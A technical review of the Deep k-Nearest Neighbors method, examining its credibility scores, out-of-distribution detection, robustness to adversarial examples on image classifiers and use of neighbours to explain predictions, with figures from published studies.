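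Searching fewer layers would take less memory and computation. The first layer of the digit network accounts for 79% of the stored numbers, and some evidence suggests that early layers contribute little. The DkNN gives every layer the same number of votes, but Dziedzic and colleagues weighted the layers unequally in their own version because Frosst and colleagues had found that only the last layer separated the classes well. For digits, they gave the last layer 94% of the weight and each of the others 2%. For the other three image sets in the table above, they gave the last layer 70% to 81%. In a larger network, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, they found it better to put more weight on several of the final layers.

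Papernot and McDaniel searched only the last hidden layer when they examined a network trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, storing that layer's activations for all 1.28 million training pictures would take about 10 gigabytes. Sitawarin and Wagner left the choice of layers to future work.

Leaving out the early layers can remove the disagreement that the DkNN is meant to detect. In the worked example, the first layer is the only one in which most of the altered picture's neighbours are cats. Without it, the altered picture's nonconformity with "dog" falls from 6 to 2, while the ordinary picture's nonconformity with "cat" falls from 3 to 1. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 3 to 1, so the altered picture would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary one.

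## Do the neighbours' labels give a trustworthy measure of confidence?

A classifier has to choose one of its labels even when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain. A digit classifier given the letter B will answer "8" or some other digit, and its softmax may give that answer a high probability. The DkNN's credibility compares the labels of an input's neighbours with what is normal for calibration examples. It is supposed to be low for out-of-distribution inputs because their neighbours should have mixed labels.

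### The 2018 tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested this with two kinds of out-of-distribution input. The first kind came from other image collections. The digit model received NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, and the house-number model received the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. For the second kind, they rotated ordinary test pictures by 45 degrees, which networks handle poorly unless they have trained on rotated pictures. They compared the DkNN's average credibility with the average softmax confidence, which is the highest probability that the softmax gives to any class:

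| Training data | Test input | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in all four cases, though only the MNIST figures support the paper's introductory claim that it stays below 10%.

These averages are weak evidence that credibility is better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, because the two scores use different scales. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability can't fall below 10%, but credibility can fall to 0. A user would reject inputs that score below some threshold, so a useful score should rank unfamiliar inputs below ordinary ones. Squaring every softmax probability would lower the average without changing this ranking. A mean credibility of 15% could also mean that every CIFAR-10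 picture scored exactly 15%, and a threshold of 10% would then reject none of them.

Papernot and Frosst also show how the scores are distributed. Credibility was low for all the NotMNIST letters, while softmax confidence was medium to high for a large share of them. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10. This makes it less likely that many inputs had high credibility despite the low averages, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs each score would catch if both rejected the same share of ordinary ones.

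Credibility also helped to find errors in the test data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where the DkNN's label had high credibility but differed from the official label. They found, among others, a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Two other house-number images were labelled with a partly visible digit on the left instead of the one in the centre. One handwritten digit was ambiguous, probably because the writer had corrected a 5 into a 0. The search found no mislabelled traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel show only a selection of the images, so it is unclear how often a high-credibility disagreement was really an error in the data, or whether a search based on high softmax confidence would have found the same images.

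### What a credibility of 10% means

Credibility is a p-value, so a credibility of 10% gives the prediction's rank among the calibration examples, not its chance of being right. However, Papernot and McDaniel write that good credibility estimates should convey how likely a prediction is to be correct.

A credibility threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs, however accurate the classifier is. This limit follows from the conformal guarantee for the true label's p-value, because credibility is never lower than that p-value.

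In the MNIST test, a prediction's credibility can be far from its chance of being right. The DkNN misclassified 0.9% of the 9,250 test digits left after calibration, or about 83. If a tenth of the digits had a credibility of 10% or less, at least 842 of those 925 predictions would be correct, so a prediction with such low credibility would have at least a 91% chance of being right. If we added 9,250 letters and all of them also had a credibility of 10% or less, fewer than one in ten of the low-credibility predictions would be right, although the credibility of each digit wouldn't change. The chance of being right depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and credibility, as a p-value, doesn't measure that.

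The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration data. If a new camera made ordinary pictures darker, the threshold could reject far more than a tenth of them. There is also no guarantee that it will reject any particular share of letters or other unfamiliar inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel also checked credibility with reliability diagrams, which group predictions by score and show each group's accuracy. If the score is a probability, predictions that score between 0.3 and 0.4 should be right about 35% of the time, so the accuracies should follow a diagonal line. On ordinary test data, the softmax came closer to this line than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel note, however, that the softmax gave most pictures a confidence above 0.8, whereas credibility scores covered the whole range on harder data such as SVHN. They consider this wider spread useful for recognising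 unfamiliar inputs.

However, the diagonal is the wrong standard for a p-value. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary pictures have credibilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 100 pictures in each tenth of the range. To follow the diagonal, the classifier would have to be right for 5 pictures in the lowest group, 15 in the next and so on up to 95, or only 500 in total. The DkNN for SVHN was right for 90.9% of its test pictures, so if their credibilities were evenly spread, most of its groups would have to lie above the diagonal.

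The wide range of credibilities isn't evidence of quality either. Credibility is a p-value, which is based on an input's rank among the calibration examples, and ranks spread out unless many examples tie. Ties are likely on easy data, because every picture whose neighbours all share its label has a nonconformity of 0 and a credibility of 1.

Low credibility can also mean either that the input is ambiguous or that the network never trained on anything similar. Papernot and McDaniel make the same criticism of the softmax, which may give two labels equal probability in either case. Suppose 8 of an input's 15 neighbours are cats. Its nonconformity with "cat" is 7 whether the other neighbours are all dogs or come from seven different classes, so the credibility is the same. The p-value of the second-best label can help to distinguish the two cases, because "dog" has much more support in the first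 than any of the seven classes has in the second.

### Mixing the classes on purpose

If credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, one might expect it to work best when each class forms its own tight cluster in the hidden layers. Frosst and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. They measured how mixed the classes are with the soft nearest neighbour loss, adapted from earlier work by Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton. For a batch of b examples with representations xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

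loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ log( Sᵢ / Aᵢ )

Sᵢ = the sum of exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / T) over all other examples j with the same label as i

Aᵢ = the same sum over all other examples, whatever their label

The fraction Sᵢ / Aᵢ is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of i has the same class as i, when closer neighbours are more likely to be picked. Suppose the temperature T is 1 and a cat has two neighbours, another cat at a squared distance of 1 and a dog at a squared distance of 2. The probability of picking the other cat is 73%, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the dog moves to a squared distance of 0.5, the probability falls to 38% and the loss rises to 0.97. A high loss therefore means that the classes are entangled. At low temperatures, only the closest examples affect the loss, and raising the temperature gives distant ones more weight. Frosst and colleagues use whichever temperature gives the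 lowest loss.

They then added this loss to the quantity that training minimises:

total = classification error + α × (sum of the soft nearest neighbour losses of the hidden layers)

With a negative α, training rewards hidden layers for mixing the classes, while the output layer still has to separate them. Frosst and colleagues searched for the best α on CIFAR-10, allowing both signs, and arrived at large negative values. Mixing raised average accuracy from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on FashionMNIST, but only from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. It also delayed and reduced overfitting on SVHN.

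To test unfamiliar inputs, they gave CIFAR-10 pictures to two networks trained on SVHN's house numbers and used t-SNE to plot the output layer's scores in two dimensions. In the ordinary network, the CIFAR-10 pictures lay close to the house numbers. In the network trained to mix classes, they formed a separate cluster. This suggests that mixing makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise, but t-SNE can distort distances, and the plot doesn't show the hidden layers that training had mixed or how many unfamiliar inputs a DkNN would catch. The closer match between credibility and accuracy on adversarial examples is more direct evidence.

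Papernot and Frosst hypothesise that mixing encourages hidden layers to group inputs by similarities that don't depend on class. An ordinary network may place an unfamiliar picture inside a class's cluster because the picture has a few of that class's features. Grouping by other similarities would make the picture more likely to lie away from the training data and to have fewer neighbours than normal from the predicted class.

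Spreading out the representations may matter as much as mixing the classes. Frosst and colleagues also tried mixing the classes by training digit networks to maximise the triplet loss, which compares an example's distance to a member of its own class with its distance to a member of another class. This didn't improve the DkNN's credibility and seemed to make it worse. In a two-dimensional illustration, maximising the triplet loss packed the points densely around a circle, whereas the soft nearest neighbour loss spread them out.

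### Measuring distance instead of counting labels

Other methods score an input by its distances to the training examples, which the DkNN uses only to select neighbours. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, combine distances with labels in a trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the one the classifier chose. Before measuring distances, the full method removes a share of each class's training examples from the sparsest regions, because these may be outliers.

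Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trust score could separate a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on ordinary data. On five small datasets with relatively few dimensions, it did so better than the classifier's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On images, they measured distances in the last layers of convolutional networks and left out the filtering step. The score improved on the softmax little or not at all for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. On a small digit dataset, the score's advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

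The score's theoretical guarantee is also limited. Under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The score can therefore reveal unreasonable predictions, but not mistakes that even the best classifier would make.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, leave out the labels. They take the representation φ(x) in the last hidden layer, scale it to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

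z = φ(x) / |φ(x)|

score = −|z − z₍ₖ₎|

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the scaled representation of the k-th neighbour. An input counts as unfamiliar if its score falls below a threshold, which is usually set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The labels affect the result only through the network's training.

A simple example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose that a layer places all dogs at 0 and all cats at 5 on a line, with many training pictures at each point. The network predicts "cat" for a clear picture of a cat at 5.5, a blurred animal at 2.6 and a tractor at 20. Without scaling the representations, the methods give:

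| Input | Five nearest neighbours | Trust score | Distance to the fifth neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 5 cats | 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 | 0.5 |
| Blurred animal | 5 cats | 2.6 / 2.4 = 1.08 | 2.4 |
| Tractor | 5 cats | 20 / 15 = 1.33 | 15 |

Counting labels can't distinguish these inputs, because all their neighbours are cats. The trust score is low for both the blurred animal and the tractor, but it doesn't show that they are unusual for different reasons. The distance clearly identifies the tractor as unfamiliar.

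The example also helps explain two results about training that seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues got much better results from networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, which uses the labels to pull members of a class together, while Frosst and colleagues got better results by mixing the classes. Tight clusters leave empty space in which an unfamiliar input is far from all the training data, so they should help methods that measure distance. But they also make the labels of that input's nearest neighbours uniform, which should hurt methods that count labels. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Sun and colleagues' contrastive networks were also more accurate on ordinary pictures, which may account for part of their advantage.

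### How nearest-neighbour detectors rank

Researchers usually compare out-of-distribution detectors by their false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass. A lower rate is better. Sun and colleagues reported these averages in 2022, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
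|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.67% | 66.95% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94% | 87.43% |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 29.15% | 54.68% |
| The same, with contrastive training | 11.07% | 38.47% |

The Mahalanobis distance uses labels, because it measures how far an input is from the class means, adjusted for variation within classes. It did worse than the label-free distance in this comparison. But the label-free method's advantage over the softmax on ImageNet came almost entirely from pictures of textures. It let through 10.90% of these, while the softmax let through 68.00%. On the other three test sets, the softmax did slightly better, letting through 66.6% of images on average, compared with 68.9% for the label-free method.

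In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that scaling representations to length 1 lowered the false positive rate on ImageNet by 61 points with contrastive training. Ordinary inputs tend to have longer representations than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling, similar ordinary inputs can lie far apart. The DkNN avoids this problem by using the cosine. Sun and colleagues also found that searching a random 1% of the ImageNet training pictures worked about as well as searching all of them when they reduced k in proportion. This would remove most of the storage a distance-based detector needs, but they didn't test it with label counts, which the DkNN uses.

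Nearest-neighbour distance does less well in newer comparisons, and its rank depends on the test data and the network. In *RankOOD* (2025), it let through 27.3% of pictures that differed clearly from the training classes, while the softmax let through 35.4%. It did worse than the softmax on pictures that resembled the training classes, letting through 60.2% against 54.8%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks it third on average on CIFAR-10 but notes that on ImageNet, methods that do well on one network often do less well on others.

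For example, *MahaVar* (2026) reports that on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had a false positive rate of 61.4%, compared with 38.3% for SCALE, a method that adjusts the last hidden layer's activations before computing the class scores. On another network, the rate for nearest-neighbour distance was still about 60%, but SCALE's rose to 87.6%.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report the hardest recent test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but is labelled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or species. They tried 21 detectors on eight networks, and even the best combination failed to flag 64.4% of the pictures.

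Nearest-neighbour distance ranked between 17th and 19th on all eight networks. The softmax did better on seven of them, although the gap was sometimes small for a test with only 655 pictures. Nearest-neighbour distance beat the softmax on two networks by a measure that covers all possible thresholds.

The same results offer some evidence that labels can help. One of the 21 detectors averages the training representations of each class and measures the cosine between the input and the closest class mean. It beat nearest-neighbour distance on all eight networks, by 4.6 to 16.5 points. A newer version of the Mahalanobis distance also beat it on all eight. This version first scales representations to length 1, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours. Both methods use labels to group the training pictures and then measure distance. Averaging many pictures may also help by reducing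 the influence of single unusual training examples, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

The 21 detectors don't include the DkNN, so these results don't show how well counting labels across layers would work on such pictures. An unknown breed of dog might have neighbours from several known breeds and receive a low credibility, but many ordinary dogs would have mixed neighbours too. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) returns to the idea that an input's path through the layers contains useful information. It scores how surprising this path is, adds that score to detectors that use only the final representation, including nearest-neighbour distance, and presents the two as complementary evidence.

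## Do the neighbours' labels expose adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is a harder test for the DkNN than a letter given to a digit classifier, because an attacker has altered the input to cause an error. The change can be too small for people to notice. The DkNN's defence relies on many of the input's neighbours in earlier layers staying the same when the attack changes the network's final answer.

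### Disagreement between layers

Papernot and Frosst explain that a small change to a picture typically grows from layer to layer, so it affects the neighbours in late layers first. In their interactive demonstration, gradually increasing the change moves the input towards the wrong class first at the output layer, then at the layer before it and finally at the earliest layer.

Papernot and McDaniel looked for evidence of this by counting the different labels among an input's 75 neighbours. This count falls towards the output for all inputs. In the lower layers of their traffic-sign network, it was higher for altered signs than for ordinary ones.

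The explanation doesn't quite predict this. If the early layers kept an altered stop sign among other stop signs, its neighbours there would be about as uniform as before. A higher count of labels suggests that the alteration had already made its neighbours more varied. The count also doesn't show how the neighbours are divided. Seventy stop signs and one sign from each of five other kinds give a count of six, while an almost even split between two kinds gives a count of only two.

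Sitawarin and Wagner give an example that fits the explanation better. They compared the neighbours of a handwritten 6 before and after several attacks, most of which made the DkNN answer "5". In the first of the four layers, the altered digit's neighbours were generally still sixes, while in the last layer almost all were fives. Both patterns raise the nonconformity, so the DkNN could in principle detect either.

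### Attacks aimed only at the network

Papernot and McDaniel first tested three standard attacks designed to fool the network, without regard to its neighbours. The fast gradient sign method alters the picture in one step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the share of altered pictures that the network and the DkNN still classified correctly:

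| Data | Attack | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
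| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The DkNN recovered most of the correct answers under the Carlini-Wagner attack but few under the basic iterative method. The Carlini-Wagner attack changes each picture as little as it can, and relatively few of the altered pictures' neighbours had the label that the network predicted. The true class therefore often kept the most votes across all layers. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the basic iterative method gives pictures some characteristics of the wrong class. This would also explain why pictures altered by this method often fool other networks.

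Low credibility can expose an attack even when the DkNN's answer is wrong. Credibility was below 0.5 for most altered traffic signs, while the softmax often gave wrong answers a confidence above 0.9 under the two gradient attacks. Papernot and Frosst report that credibility under the basic iterative method was most often around 0.2.

However, a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to half of ordinary inputs, and a threshold of 0.2 up to a fifth, so these scores don't show that a practical threshold would catch most attacks.

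### Attacks aimed at the DkNN

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Papernot and McDaniel tried one that altered a picture so that its representation in the first layer resembled that of a picture from another class. They expected the representations in later layers to become similar too. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for SVHN, on a scale from 0 to 1. It succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST digits and 70.0% of the SVHN house numbers.

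Papernot and McDaniel argue that many of these successes shouldn't count against the DkNN. In the examples they show, the altered pictures are either ambiguous or now seem to show the wrong digit. If an attack turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, "8" is a reasonable answer. They conclude that limiting pixel changes is a poor way to define attacks that preserve a picture's meaning. This is a fair criticism of the test, but they show only a selection of images, so we can't tell how many of the successful attacks changed what people would see.

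The low success rate on MNIST came partly from the choice of attack. Sitawarin and Wagner tested their version of the DkNN with an attack that took neighbours in all layers into account. With a limit of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack left the DkNN's accuracy at 88.91%, while the new attack reduced it to 17.44%. With a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

### The dispute over credibility

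A wrong answer does less harm if the DkNN also flags it as unreliable. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore tested rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1. Most of their adversarial digits fell below this threshold, but 28% passed at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at a limit of 0.3. The threshold also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, a loss of about 710 correct answers on 9,250 digits.

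In their 2019 blog post, Papernot and Frosst reply that accuracy figures alone can't show whether the DkNN is robust, because a successful attack must make it give a wrong answer with high credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner had found that most of their examples had low credibility. Papernot and Frosst also object that many of the altered digits were ambiguous, such as threes whose loops the attack had closed to form eights. They attribute both problems to the attack being free to choose which wrong class to aim for, since it could pick one that the digit already resembled.

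The first objection is right that the 17.44% figure counts errors a threshold would catch, but the threshold results partly answer it. At a limit of 0.2, the DkNN misclassified about 83% of the digits, and 28% of these errors would pass the threshold. An attacker could get an accepted wrong answer for roughly 23% of all digits, or 43% at the higher limit. The reply mentions the low credibilities but not the share of examples that passed.

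Sitawarin and Wagner also point out that they had not designed their attack to maximise credibility, so an attack with that goal might get more examples past the threshold. Another of their results suggests that higher credibility was possible. When they limited the total change to a digit instead of the change to each pixel, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the successful examples had an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.10 under the pixel limit. The total change was about the same size in both attacks. The average of 0.38 doesn't show how many examples would pass a threshold of 0.1.

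The objection about ambiguity is harder to assess because neither side reports how people would label the examples that passed. Sitawarin and Wagner concede that a few of their examples might change a person's answer, and that attacks limited by total change often alter the digit's shape. They say that attacks limited by the change to each pixel usually spread the change over the whole picture without noticeably altering its meaning. The figures of 28% and 43% come from attacks with the per-pixel limit, so ambiguity probably explains only part of them.

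A later experiment gives the DkNN more support. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so turning 12 black pixels white has a size of about 3.5. Their improved attack fooled the DkNN with alterations averaging 1.75, but these examples had very low credibility. The average rose to 3.39 when they required at least about 98% of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, which gives a credibility of 0.275 or more, and to 4.03 when they required a credibility of 1.

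Changes of this size were clearly visible and gave the digits features of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter for this kind of attack on MNIST, though they warn that a better attack could prove them wrong. The result supports Papernot and Frosst's argument that high credibility is hard to fake without changing what the picture shows. But a threshold of 0.275 would reject more ordinary digits than one of 0.1, which had already lowered accuracy by almost 8 points. The experiment doesn't show how large a change an attacker would need to pass the lower threshold.

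### Neighbours in other representations

If an attack succeeds because a small change to the picture moves its representation a long way, a network with more stable representations should make the neighbours more reliable. Adversarial training aims for this by training the network on altered pictures with their correct labels. Sitawarin and Wagner combined it with the DkNN and with a simpler method that searches only the last convolutional layer. In 2020, they compared their original attack with the improved one on 100 MNIST digits per model. They attacked the two plain networks with the Carlini-Wagner method instead:

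| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Mean change needed, original attack | Mean change needed, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.78% | – | 1.40 (Carlini-Wagner) |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | 2.83 (Carlini-Wagner) |
| DkNN, ordinary training | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarial training | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| One-layer search, ordinary training | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
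| One-layer search, adversarial training | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

The one-layer search with adversarial training appeared more robust than the adversarially trained network alone under the original attack, but it was less robust under the improved one. Neighbours still made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, and they made the adversarially trained network more accurate on ordinary digits. But none of the nearest-neighbour defences was as robust as adversarial training alone, so most of the robustness in these combinations seems to come from the training.

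A network can learn robust representations without labels. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compares one-layer searches in networks with different training goals. One was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels. Fooling a search in its representations took an average change of 3.07, compared with 2.11 for an ordinary classifier. The autoencoder search classified 95.1% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.7% for the classifier search.

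In a network trained to separate the classes in its hidden layers, the neighbours gave the right answer for 99.4% of ordinary digits. But an average change of only 1.71 was enough to fool the search, the lowest figure for any of the representations. The sizes of these changes come from the original attack and may be too high, but the results still suggest that sorting ordinary inputs well by label can make a layer's neighbours easier to manipulate.

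On CIFAR-10, the same method depended even more on adversarial training. Adding nearest neighbours to an ordinary ResNet lowered the average change needed to fool it from 0.21 to 0.14. Adding them to an adversarially trained ResNet raised the average from 1.24 to 2.30, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only one point, to 79.5%. The improved attack of 2020 was tested only on MNIST, so it is unclear how much of this gain would remain against it.

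All these sizes describe what a particular attack found, and a stronger attack could find smaller changes. The 2019 paper therefore also includes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It uses only the single nearest neighbour and an autoencoder whose encoder never increases the distance between two inputs. Let d₁ be the distance from an input's representation to the nearest example of its own class, and d₂ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. No alteration smaller than

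(d₂ − d₁) / 2

can then change the answer. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 5, for instance, a change of just under 1.5 could increase the first distance to almost 3.5 and reduce the second to just over 3.5, which leaves the right class closer.

In the encoder's first layer, this guaranteed that changes smaller than 0.5 could not alter the answer for 80% of test digits, and that changes smaller than 1 could not alter it for 36%. The guarantees were weaker in deeper layers, because the encoder brought examples of different classes closer together. They were slightly stronger for raw pixels than for any hidden layer. So, at least for digits, the neighbours can provide a guarantee even if no hidden layer has learned anything about labels.

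### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to look for attacks in hidden layers. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that most detectors still depend on a score learned or calculated from the classifier's internal response. An attacker who knows the network and the detector can also calculate this score and try to keep it normal while causing an error. *GraphRectify* (2026) reviews such detectors and stresses the importance of evaluating them with strong, carefully configured attacks.

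In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compare the DkNN with newer detectors on larger networks. They measure how often a detector rates an adversarial picture as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the DkNN scored between 51% and 62% on five attacks. On ImageNet, it scored 89%, 78% and 69% on three attacks. None of these attacks took the detector into account.

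Their own detector also looks for disagreement between layers, but doesn't use labels. It includes small networks, trained on ordinary pictures, that reconstruct earlier layers' representations from the last hidden layer's. The reconstruction fails if a picture's early and late representations don't match the way they do in ordinary pictures. The detector also checks whether slight transformations of the picture change the network's output more than expected. On CIFAR-10, it scored about 96% or more on all five attacks.

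To see why this works, Yun and colleagues compared pictures with altered versions and measured how much the difference grew at each layer. In 88% of adversarial pictures, the growth exceeded the normal range in at least one layer, compared with 4% of pictures altered by harmless changes such as cropping. On average, the layer with the most growth accounted for 70% of the total. This supports the idea that attacks disturb the normal relation between layers, although a detector in use doesn't have the original picture for comparison.

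The new detector was much weaker against an adaptive attack. Yun and colleagues set its threshold to reject 5% of ordinary pictures and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by about 0.03. Of the pictures that the network originally classified correctly, only 21% to 23% were either still classified correctly after the attack or flagged by the detector. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the share to between 93% and 94%. As with nearest neighbours on digits, much of this protection may come from the classifier's training.

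Yun and colleagues also found that causing an error and avoiding one part of their detector were conflicting goals for 99.8% of the adversarial pictures they examined. This supports the general idea behind Papernot and Frosst's reply, that having to evade the detector too makes an attacker's task harder. But the added difficulty didn't prevent the adaptive attack from succeeding on more than three quarters of the pictures.

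### What detection can show about labels

When the DkNN detects an altered digit, its early neighbours often still belong to the true class. The early layers could be encoding the label, or they could be preserving the digit's appearance. An altered 6 still looks like other sixes, and neighbours in raw pixels classify about 96% of digits correctly. The autoencoder's neighbours do almost as well, although it was not trained on labels. If early layers detect shapes that members of a class happen to share, we would therefore expect detection to succeed on MNIST.

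The two explanations are easier to tell apart on harder pictures, because members of the same class can look very different. The DkNN's poor results on CIFAR-10 suggest that neighbours in the early layers are a weak guide to the label there. Its better results on ImageNet don't fit this pattern, because neighbourhoods in ImageNet networks have very mixed labels until the last layers. However, Yun and colleagues used different networks for the two datasets, so the comparison can't show whether the mixture of labels or something else caused the difference.

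Failure to detect an attack doesn't show that a layer lacks labels either. The output layer's neurons stand for labels by design, yet the neighbours in that layer are the first to change in Papernot and Frosst's demonstration. A hidden layer could likewise sort every ordinary picture by class and still place a slightly altered cat among the dogs. The successful attacks do show that a picture's representation can lie among those of dogs without the picture looking like a dog.

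## What can be learned about a network by reading its hidden layers through labels?

A DkNN's neighbours can also serve as an explanation, because a person can look at the training examples behind a prediction and judge whether they justify it. Papernot and McDaniel credit the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who suggested in 1999 comparing an input's representation in a small network with those of the training examples. Explanations are harder to evaluate than detectors, because no test set lists the true reasons for a network's answers.

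### Training pictures as reasons

Stock and Cissé found that a widely used ResNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and presented this as an example of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel repeated the test with a ResNet trained on ImageNet and looked up the ten nearest training pictures in the last hidden layer. Seven showed black basketball players and three white ones. The basketballs resembled the football in colour and were in the air, often near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel therefore conjectured that the ball had contributed to the classification. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the network classified it as "racket". The nearest pictures now all showed white tennis players on grass and matched the photograph in many details, such as white clothes and a raised hand.

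The cropping is better evidence than the neighbours because it changed the input and the network's answer changed too. The crop may also have removed other things near the ball, but the result at least fits the conjecture.

The neighbours are limited evidence of why the network gave its answer. Papernot and McDaniel displayed only pictures from the class that the network had predicted, so all ten would have come from "basketball" whatever the reason for the answer. For the same reason, the players' skin colour is hard to interpret. Obama's skin colour is the same in both versions of the photograph, yet most of the players in the neighbouring pictures are black in one case and all are white in the other. This could simply reflect who appears in ImageNet's basketball and racket pictures, and Papernot and McDaniel don't report the proportions of black and white players in those classes. They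 conclude that both skin colour and the football contributed to the answer, but they tested only the football.

Such explanations can still help with debugging. If the neighbours suggest that a network associates a sport with skin colour, its developers could add training pictures that break the association, or remove ambiguous ones. Papernot and McDaniel propose this but leave it to future work.

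### Scoring words by neighbour agreement

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, used the neighbours' labels to find out which words in a text matter to a classifier. A common method removes one word at a time and measures how far the softmax confidence falls. They measured the fall in conformity instead, which is the share of neighbours, over all the layers searched, that belong to the predicted class:

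importance of word i = conformity of the full text − conformity of the text without word i

Suppose a network retrieves 75 neighbours at each of five layers, 375 in total, and predicts that a film review is positive. If 330 of the neighbours are labelled positive, the conformity is 0.88. If removing "great" leaves 210 positive neighbours, the conformity falls to 0.56, so the importance of "great" is 0.32. If removing "film" leaves 327, the importance of "film" is less than 0.01.

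Wallace and colleagues' DkNN differs from the original only in labelling each training example with the network's own prediction for it. The count therefore shows which examples the network classifies alike, even where the official label differs. Replacing the softmax with the DkNN reduced accuracy only slightly. On film reviews, a recurrent network scored 86.7% with the softmax and 86.6% with the DkNN.

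Review sentences in the test data averaged about 20 words. The conformity method highlighted an average of 3.65 of them, compared with 5.79 for softmax confidence and 5.32 for a method based on gradients. A method that picked one word at random would highlight even fewer, so a low count alone doesn't show that a method works well. Wallace and colleagues argue that the omitted words were mostly irrelevant, such as "about" and "movie", but they support this mainly with examples.

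In one test with a clearer right answer, they replaced "great" in positive reviews with phrases such as "terribly impressive", which produced 66 examples in which "terribly" isn't negative. They ranked the words in each example from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients and 1.68 with softmax confidence, so both methods usually ranked it as the most negative word. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

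The method can also reveal shortcuts. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier studies had found that some words in the second sentence give the answer away, because they occur mostly with one label. Wallace and colleagues checked how important each method considered 15 of these words, where a rank of 1 means the most important word in the input. These are some of the results:

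| Word | Label it suggests | Average rank, conformity | Average rank, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| animal | Entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| outdoors | Entailment | 2.93 | 3.26 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than softmax confidence did, and the two methods tied on "nobody". This suggests, but does not prove, that the network uses these shortcuts. No one knows how much the network relies on each word, so the test assumes that the better method ranks known shortcuts higher.

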